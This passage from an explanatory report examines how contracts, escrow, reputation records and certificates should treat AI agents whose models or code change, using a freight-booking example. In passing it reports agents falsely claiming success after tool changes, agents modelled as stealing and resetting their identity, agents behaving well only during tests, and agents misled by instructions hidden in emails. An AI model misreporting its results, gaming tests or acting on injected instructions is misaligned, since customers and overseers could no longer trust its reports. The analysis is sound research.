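The frozen version and the emergency patch conflict if the flaw is in the version that the owner has promised to preserve. The patch should then take priority, because the importer wants its bookings to finish as agreed, but not if that means leaking its data. The contract can limit such a patch to what the repair requires and let the importer re-test afterwards.

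A right to re-test is also of little use unless the contract specifies what happens after the test. The parties could agree that the old version stays in service if more than 4% of confirmed test bookings fail. Without a figure, the freight company and the importer would have to argue about whether the result was good enough while the notice period ran out.

The warehouse still isn't a party to this contract, but many legal systems let a contract give enforceable rights to a named outsider. The importer could therefore insist on naming the warehouse in the terms about meaning, notice and testing. The freight company will probably charge for that, because it would be accepting liability to a firm that pays it nothing.

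How the parties divide responsibility also affects which agents they are willing to use. Tang and Saadé expect firms to adopt agents cautiously if the firms bear all the risk, and platforms to restrict agents severely if the platforms bear it. If nobody knows who bears it, firms may put off using agents, and people who suffer harm may get no compensation. Some of the experts they consulted favoured settling responsibility in advance, even while the law is unclear, since firms can then price the risk and insure against it.

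### Escrow and other ways to secure a promise

How reliable a contract is depends on the other side's willingness to keep it or the courts' ability to enforce it. Commitment devices penalize breaking a promise or make it impossible, which helps when parties would cooperate if they could trust each other. In escrow, for example, a neutral party holds money and releases it when an agreed condition is met.

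Suppose the freight company places $10,000 in escrow, and the warehouse receives $960 from it for every confirmed truck that fails to arrive. The deposit covers ten missing trucks. It would last about 26 working days at the old failure rate of 2%, and about ten working days after change (c). The money would stay in escrow if the company replaced the agent's model, sold the agent or shut it down, because no part of the arrangement runs inside the agent.

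A commitment that exists only inside the agent is much less secure. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a device modifies an agent's weights so that it will take a promised action, but the user can still prevent the action by shutting the agent down. Replacing the model would also prevent it, perhaps without anyone intending to break the promise.

It is safer to release the importer's payment to the freight company from escrow on an event that the agent can't declare, such as a truck passing through the port's gate. If the payment were released when the agent reported a booking as confirmed, change (c) would release it before any carrier had accepted, because the meaning of "confirmed" would have changed while the escrow terms stayed the same.

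A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes payments automatically, can serve as the neutral party, and both sides can read its rules beforehand. Chan and colleagues say its main limit is that it needs a reliable digital source of facts about the physical world. The warehouse's own gate sensor would be a poor choice, because the warehouse gets paid when a truck doesn't come. Because payment is automatic, the contract would also pay out if a changed agent had misunderstood the importer and committed the importer's money to the wrong deal.

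Chan and colleagues also discuss assurance contracts, in which each party's pledge takes effect only if enough others pledge too. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way. The seven firms that considered a shared night shift could use one, with a deposit that any firm forfeits to the others if its agent stays out. As before, a firm earns 4 if all seven agents take part, 3 if its own stays out, and nothing if it turns up in vain. With a 5% chance of change for each agent, the average result per firm is

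$$4 \times 0.95^7 + 3 \times 0.05 \approx 2.94,$$

which is slightly less than the 3 from working alone. Deposits don't alter this average, because they only move money from the firms whose agents stayed out to the firms whose agents came. They can help by giving owners a reason to keep their agents stable. If the threat of losing a deposit cut each agent's chance of changing to 3%, the average would rise to about 3.32, and the night shift would be worth running.

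## Deciding how much reputation and certification a changed agent keeps

Escrow protects only the parties who set it up. A firm dealing with the freight agent for the first time has to judge it by its record, which may include customers' ratings, a count of failed bookings and a certifier's test results. When the agent changes, somebody has to decide how much of that record still counts.

### Stale trust and clean slates

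If an agent keeps its whole record after every change, its owner can build trust with a good version and still benefit from that trust after switching to a cheaper, worse one. Suppose 2% of the freight agent's first 1,000 confirmed bookings failed, and the company then switches to a cheaper model that fails 10% of the time. The agent's average failure rate doesn't reach the warehouse's 4% limit until the new model has made 333 bookings. At 20 bookings a day, that takes nearly 17 working days and costs a warehouse that relies on the average about $20,000.

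If every change erases an agent's record, the freight company has a reason to leave a security flaw unfixed, because by fixing it the company would lose the trust it earned from 1,000 bookings. A company with a bad agent has a reason to make trivial changes, because renaming one variable would erase the agent's past failures from its record.

A long record can also mislead when the owner has changed nothing. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed agents' tools without telling them. Experienced agents then failed most of their tasks, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. The experienced agents repeated calls that had worked before, even when the tool's definition showed the change, and then reported success. Announcing the update barely helped. If a carrier redesigned its booking system, the freight agent's months of notes could therefore become a handicap, even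 though its record looked impressive.

### Cheap names make newcomers pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studied a similar problem among people who could change their names on the internet. In its model, a large population plays a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs each round. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction $\alpha$ of the players. Everyone can see what each name has done before.

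If players can't change their names, they can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and everyone cooperates. But if they can change names freely, a cheater can take a new one and look like an innocent newcomer. The players could all threaten to stop cooperating permanently after anyone defects once, but then one malicious player or one mistyped key would end cooperation across the whole market.

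A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who sometimes defects in return. Cheats then have a reason not to start again. In a large population where mistakes are rare, established players have to defect against newcomers with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)},$$

and the average payoff per round falls from 1 to $1-\alpha/(2-\alpha)$. If 10% of players are new each round, $q$ is about 58% and the average payoff is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do noticeably better, so some mistreatment of honest newcomers is unavoidable in their model. In real markets the dues take milder forms. A new seller on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and a new freight agent might be paid only after its trucks arrive.

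Wiping the record after every update would greatly increase the loss from these dues, because established agents would keep becoming newcomers again. If updates raised the share of newcomers from 10% to 30%, the loss would rise from 5% to about 18% by the same calculation. If the share exceeded about 38%, established agents couldn't deter cheating even by defecting against every newcomer, because a good reputation wouldn't last long enough to be worth protecting.

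Friedman and Resnick also consider charging for names, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out poorer people who would have behaved well. They prefer to give each person one name per market that can't be replaced. An intermediary can make sure that nobody gets two, and still not learn which name belongs to whom. It signs each name without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper that copies the signature onto the letter inside. A registry could issue one such name to each firm and list all of the firm's agents and versions under it, though it would have to stop firms from collecting extra names through subsidiaries.

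### When a good reputation makes cheating tempting

A good reputation gives an agent something to lose, but it also brings in more business to steal from. *Tempting the Agent* models both effects. An agent's record has a level, meaning how good its ratings are, and a depth, meaning how much evidence supports them. In each round the agent can work honestly for a fee $f$ per dollar of business, or steal a share $\theta$ of that business and restart with a damaged record. Let $\beta$ be how much the next round counts compared with this one. If reputation changes slowly and there is no deposit to lose, a better record makes cheating more tempting when

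$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\beta}.$$

The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee on that dollar of business in every round from now on. Suppose the fee is 6% and the agent could steal 70% of the dollar. With $\beta = 0.95$, the fees are worth 1.20, which is more than the 0.70 it could steal, so a better record gives the agent more reason to be honest. With $\beta = 0.9$, they are worth only 0.60, so a better record gives it more reason to cheat. Whether cheating is actually profitable also depends on the cost of restarting.

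In the paper's numerical results, cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when a cheating agent had to restart under a new identity than when it kept its old name with a worse rating. An agent that keeps its name also keeps the history it has built up. Requiring a deposit generally deters cheating too, but it ties up honest agents' money, and they respond by putting less effort into quality.

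The threat of losing a reputation deters an owner from misconduct only if starting over is expensive. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) points out that the penalty can't exceed the cost of resetting the identity. If misconduct would lose the freight company $50,000 of future business but it could replace its identity for $2,000, the effective penalty is only $2,000.

Both papers are theoretical, and *Tempting the Agent* deals with misconduct rather than honest updates. Forcing a restart makes sense as a deterrent to theft, but change (b) only tidied the code, so there is no misconduct to deter.

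### Whether an AI agent can have a reputation at all

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation can't work for agents built on language models. Reputation shows how someone has behaved and punishes bad conduct by taking away future business. They list eight conditions that reputation needs and trace all of them to the human body, which lasts, suffers and can't be copied.

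They think agents fail these conditions because an agent is an assembly of replaceable parts, its persona can change with a prompt, its memory is detachable, and copies of it cost almost nothing. They compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, where the score belongs to one name but different personalities may act under it. The last column of the table shows what happens if the reputation belongs to the freight company instead.

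| Condition | Why Hu and colleagues think agents fail it | Does the freight company meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting identity | The parts change while the name stays | Yes, it is one registered firm |
| Continuity of behaviour | A new model or prompt can act differently | Partly, because its standards may last longer than its versions |
| Repeated dealings | The agent may be a different one next time | Yes, while it stays in business |
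| Memory | An owner can erase or edit it | Yes, in its files and its staff |
| Observable conduct | An agent may behave well only during tests | Partly, since the warehouse sees which trucks come |
| Sensitivity to punishment | Bad ratings don't hurt a model or durably change it | Yes, it loses customers |
| Costly identity | A new copy takes seconds to start | Mostly, since a new firm needs contracts and insurance |
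| Learning from others' punishment | Each agent works in its own separate context | Yes, rival firms hear about it |

Hu and colleagues answer several objections. Corporations have reputations without having bodies, but they reply that shareholders, executives and employees bear the consequences. More stable models would help with shifting personas, but not with replaceable parts, detachable memory or easy copying. Models that learn continually may remember consequences better, but their behaviour will also shift more. They think product reviews work because manufacturers are liable and products don't change without notice after being reviewed.

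The most important objection is that people can hold the owner responsible instead. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's services, which have identifiable operators. They expect it to fail as chains of delegation grow longer and people take the blame for agents they barely control. Holding the owner responsible fails completely when an agent has no operator, such as one that pays for its own servers.

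They would replace reputation with rules enforced in advance. Their system would verify an agent's exact configuration, monitor its actions as they happen, and automatically restrict or stop it when it broke a rule. Such a rule could prevent change (c), the early confirmation, but no rule can guarantee that a truck arrives. The warehouse would still need to know how often carriers cancel after accepting, which requires a record of some kind.

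### A reputation for the owner and a record for each version

Hu and colleagues' argument is strongest against a single score attached to an agent's name. It is much weaker if the owner and each version have separate records. The owner's record would cover conduct such as fraud, hidden changes and unpaid compensation, while each version's would cover results, such as how many confirmed trucks arrived.

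The owner's record makes punishment possible. Hu and colleagues say that corporate reputation rests on people who can lose money or their jobs, and the freight company has such people. Other parties can use the version's record to judge how the agent is likely to perform, whether or not the agent cares about its ratings. A car model's repair history is useful to buyers because the next car is built like the last one. For the same reason, an agent's results should be recorded under the version that produced them.

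Some of their other evidence is weaker as an argument against keeping two records. They cite a theorem that no useful reputation system can both treat all participants alike and resist fake identities. The theorem doesn't rule out a registry that verifies owners, because such a registry gives unverified agents less trust and so doesn't treat everyone alike. They also count Perrier and Bennett's identifiability score of zero as direct proof of instability, though that score may only reflect a strict matching rule.

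Even with two records, an agent can do thousands of tiny jobs in a few hours to build a good reputation, then cheat on one big job. Relying parties therefore still need to limit how much they can lose to any one agent.

Engineers have designed systems that keep both kinds of information. The identity scheme of Zhang and colleagues ties an agent's code to a responsible owner and records each new version on a public chain. *Anumati* (2026), a design for recording which policies an agent has agreed to follow, stores a fingerprint of the model, tools and reasoning settings with every agreement. The history belongs to the person or organisation behind the agent, and whoever replaces them has to consent again from the beginning.

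The same division would help if the freight company sold its agent. The buyer could inherit the version's booking results, because they describe the same software, but shouldn't inherit the seller's reputation for honesty.

### Letting old evidence expire

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proposes that a new version of an agent should start without its predecessor's evidence. The title refers to George Akerlof's analysis of markets where buyers can't tell good products from bad, so they pay only an average price, good sellers leave, and quality falls. Mittal thinks the same will happen if AI agents can advertise skills without proof.

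Under the proposal, an agent would publish its reliability at a task, how it was measured, the version tested and when the claim expires. A typical entry might list 91% reliability for version 3.2, valid for 30 days. If the owner changes the model behind the agent, earlier evidence expires immediately and the agent must be validated again.

Mittal simulated providers that could pay to raise their reliability from 55% to 92%, averaging results over 24 runs. When customers accepted every claim, almost all providers stopped paying for higher reliability. When faking a good result cost one and a half times what a provider could gain from it, 58% paid. The simulation used no language models. It tested the cost of checking claims, not the expiry rule, so it gives no evidence that discarding the old record works better than keeping part of it.

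Complete expiry also discards a lot of useful evidence after a harmless change. *AI Identity* (2026) suggests treating identity as a level of confidence that falls gradually when an agent's conduct departs from what it declared. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a labour market where older results count for less and agents can change their public reputation by taking a benchmark after training. An updated agent could likewise take a benchmark to rebuild its record before customers risk anything on it.

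### Keeping part of the record

Suppose the freight agent's old version had 98 successes and 2 failures, and its new version has had 7 successes and 3 failures. To estimate the new version's success rate, the importer starts with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count.

Let $w$ be the weight given to each old booking, from 0 to 1. The expected success rate is

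$$\frac{1 + 98w + 7}{2 + 100w + 10}.$$

| Weight on the old record | Calculation | Expected success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 106 / 112 | 95% |
| One-fifth | 27.6 / 32 | 86% |
| None | 8 / 12 | 67% |

The importer's decision can depend on how much weight the old record gets. By its earlier calculation, the agent is worth using if no more than 7% of bookings fail, and the expected failure rate is below 7% only if the weight is at least 63%. At one-fifth weight, the importer should go back to its human broker, at least until it has more results. The warehouse doesn't have to settle the weight, because it needs 96% of confirmed trucks to arrive and the expected arrival rate is below that even at full weight.

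### Where the weight comes from

A weight that somebody picks by feel is easy to dispute. A better one would depend on how far this kind of change has moved success rates in the past. Let $n$ be the number of old bookings, $p$ the old success rate and $s$ the typical size of the shift (its standard deviation). If shifts up and down are equally likely, a reasonable approximation is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{n s^2}{p(1-p)}}.$$

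With 100 old bookings and a success rate of 98%, this gives the following weights.

| Typical shift after this kind of change | Weight on the old record | Expected success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 95% |
| 1 percentage point | 66% | 93% |
| 2.8 points | 20% | 86% |
| 5 points | 7% | 78% |

The one-fifth weight is therefore right for a kind of change that typically moves the success rate by 2.8 points. A registry could estimate such figures by comparing many agents' results before and after similar updates. The formula also limits how much trust an owner can carry across a change. With a typical shift of 2.8 points, the old record never counts for more than 25 bookings, even if it contains a million, so an owner gains very little by rushing through thousands of tiny jobs before switching models.

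For the tidied code in change (b), the typical shift should be close to zero once someone has checked that the outputs match, so the record keeps nearly full weight. For change (a), the new model, the typical shift has to be estimated from other model swaps. Kang and colleagues offer a way to refine that estimate. They run the new model with the agent's stored persona, memory and rules, and compare its behaviour with that of the old agent and of the new model without them. If it behaves more like the old agent than like the new model alone, the old record deserves more weight.

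Change (c) needs two weights, one close to zero for confirmations and one close to 100% for finding cheap carriers. Change (d), the slow build-up of notes, has no single date at which to apply a weight, so each booking should count for less as it ages. If a booking loses a tenth of its remaining weight every month, it keeps about 53% of its original weight after six months.

A fixed weight has one serious flaw, which is that it ignores what the new results reveal about the change. Suppose the importer was 90% sure that the update had left the agent's reliability alone. If so, the chance of exactly three failures in ten bookings is about 0.4%. If the update could have moved the success rate anywhere, the chance is about 9%. After seeing the three failures, the importer should be only 30% sure that nothing changed. Its expected success rate is then

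$$0.30 \times 94.6\% + 0.70 \times 66.7\% \approx 75\%,$$

which is much lower than the 95% it would get by giving the old record full weight. The kind of change is a good basis for the first few bookings, but surprising results should quickly override it.

A change to an agent with a bad record shouldn't raise its expected success rate until new results or a test support the improvement. Suppose 90% of a typical new agent's bookings succeed, but only 70% of an existing agent's do. If an update wiped the existing agent's record and customers treated it as a typical new agent, its expected success rate would rise by 20 points before it had done any better. An owner who has fixed the fault can pay for a test. Fraud stays on the owner's record whichever version is running.

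### Which certificates survive a new model

A certificate often combines claims that depend on different parts of an agent. *AgentDID* (2026) includes a sample certificate with an overall benchmark score of 0.785 and separate scores for skills such as planning and using a shopping site. The sample records the version of the benchmark but not the version of the agent tested, so after a model swap a reader couldn't tell which model produced the scores. *AgentDID* also provides for certificates of legal compliance, which only suitably qualified issuers may grant.

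A claim still holds after a model swap if whatever makes it true lies outside the model. The results for the freight agent might be as follows.

| Claim | After a new model | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The freight company owns and insures the agent | Still valid, if the insurer allows the change | Ownership and insurance are matters of contract |
| The agent can't spend over $20,000 a month | Valid after a quick check | A separate program enforces the limit |
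| It confirms only after a carrier accepts | Valid if ordinary code enforces this, otherwise needs a new test | A new model may follow the same instruction differently |
| Competitors never see the importer's prices | Needs a review and a new test | A new supplier may receive the data, and the model may reveal it |
| At most 4% of confirmed trucks fail to arrive | Needs a new test | The model chooses the carriers |
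| Instructions hidden in emails can't mislead it | Needs a new test | Models differ in how easily outsiders can trick them |

The certifier should issue each claim about an agent separately, so that replacing the model doesn't cancel the proof of ownership. Owners would also have a reason to enforce important promises in ordinary code, because those promises would be cheaper to recertify.

Testing the 4% claim can take hundreds of staged bookings. If 75 bookings all succeed, the certifier can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 4%, but an agent that fails 2% of the time would pass this test only about 22% of the time. A fairer test would use 500 bookings and allow up to 12 failures. The agent with a 2% failure rate would then pass about 79% of the time, and an agent with a 4% failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time.

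During the test, the certifier can suspend the affected claims without revoking them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists a change of prompt or model among the reasons to withdraw an agent's authority, and it separates suspended agents from retired ones so that their records survive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that model developers should signal material changes, such as fine-tuning, and that the companies that deploy agents should arrange for the agents' credentials to be checked again.

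### Who should pay for the new test

Owners will often buy too little testing on their own. Xie shows that a seller pays for verification only until more would no longer benefit the seller, even if buyers and others would gain from more. Suppose the freight agent's €600 re-test is worth €400 to the freight company, because it would keep some customers who might otherwise leave. The test is also worth €200 to the importer and €150 to the warehouse. Its total value is €750, but the company won't buy it alone. If the importer contributes €120 and the warehouse €90, the company pays €390, and each of the three pays less than the test is worth to it.

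Sellers can also buy too much verification. In Xie's model, this happens when the evidence mainly helps a seller justify a higher price. A relying party should therefore contribute only to tests of claims it uses.

The owner should normally pay the largest share of the cost of a test, because it chooses most changes and can weigh that cost against the benefit of the update. But when a developer retires a model, hundreds of owners may need similar tests in the same month, and they could split the cost of testing the replacement model. For security patches, a certifier could charge a flat annual fee, so that an owner never saves money by leaving a flaw in place. A customer that wants a stricter limit than everyone else, such as the vaccine importer, should pay for the extra bookings needed to test it.

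An owner that pays for certification may look for a lenient certifier. Mittal proposes that certifiers deposit money, which goes to users if repeating the test shows that the original result was inflated. Users can also compare a certifier's predictions with their own experience. If a certifier keeps predicting that 4% of the trucks from agents it approves won't come, and the warehouse keeps finding that 7% don't, the warehouse should trust that certifier less, whichever version of an agent it is certifying.
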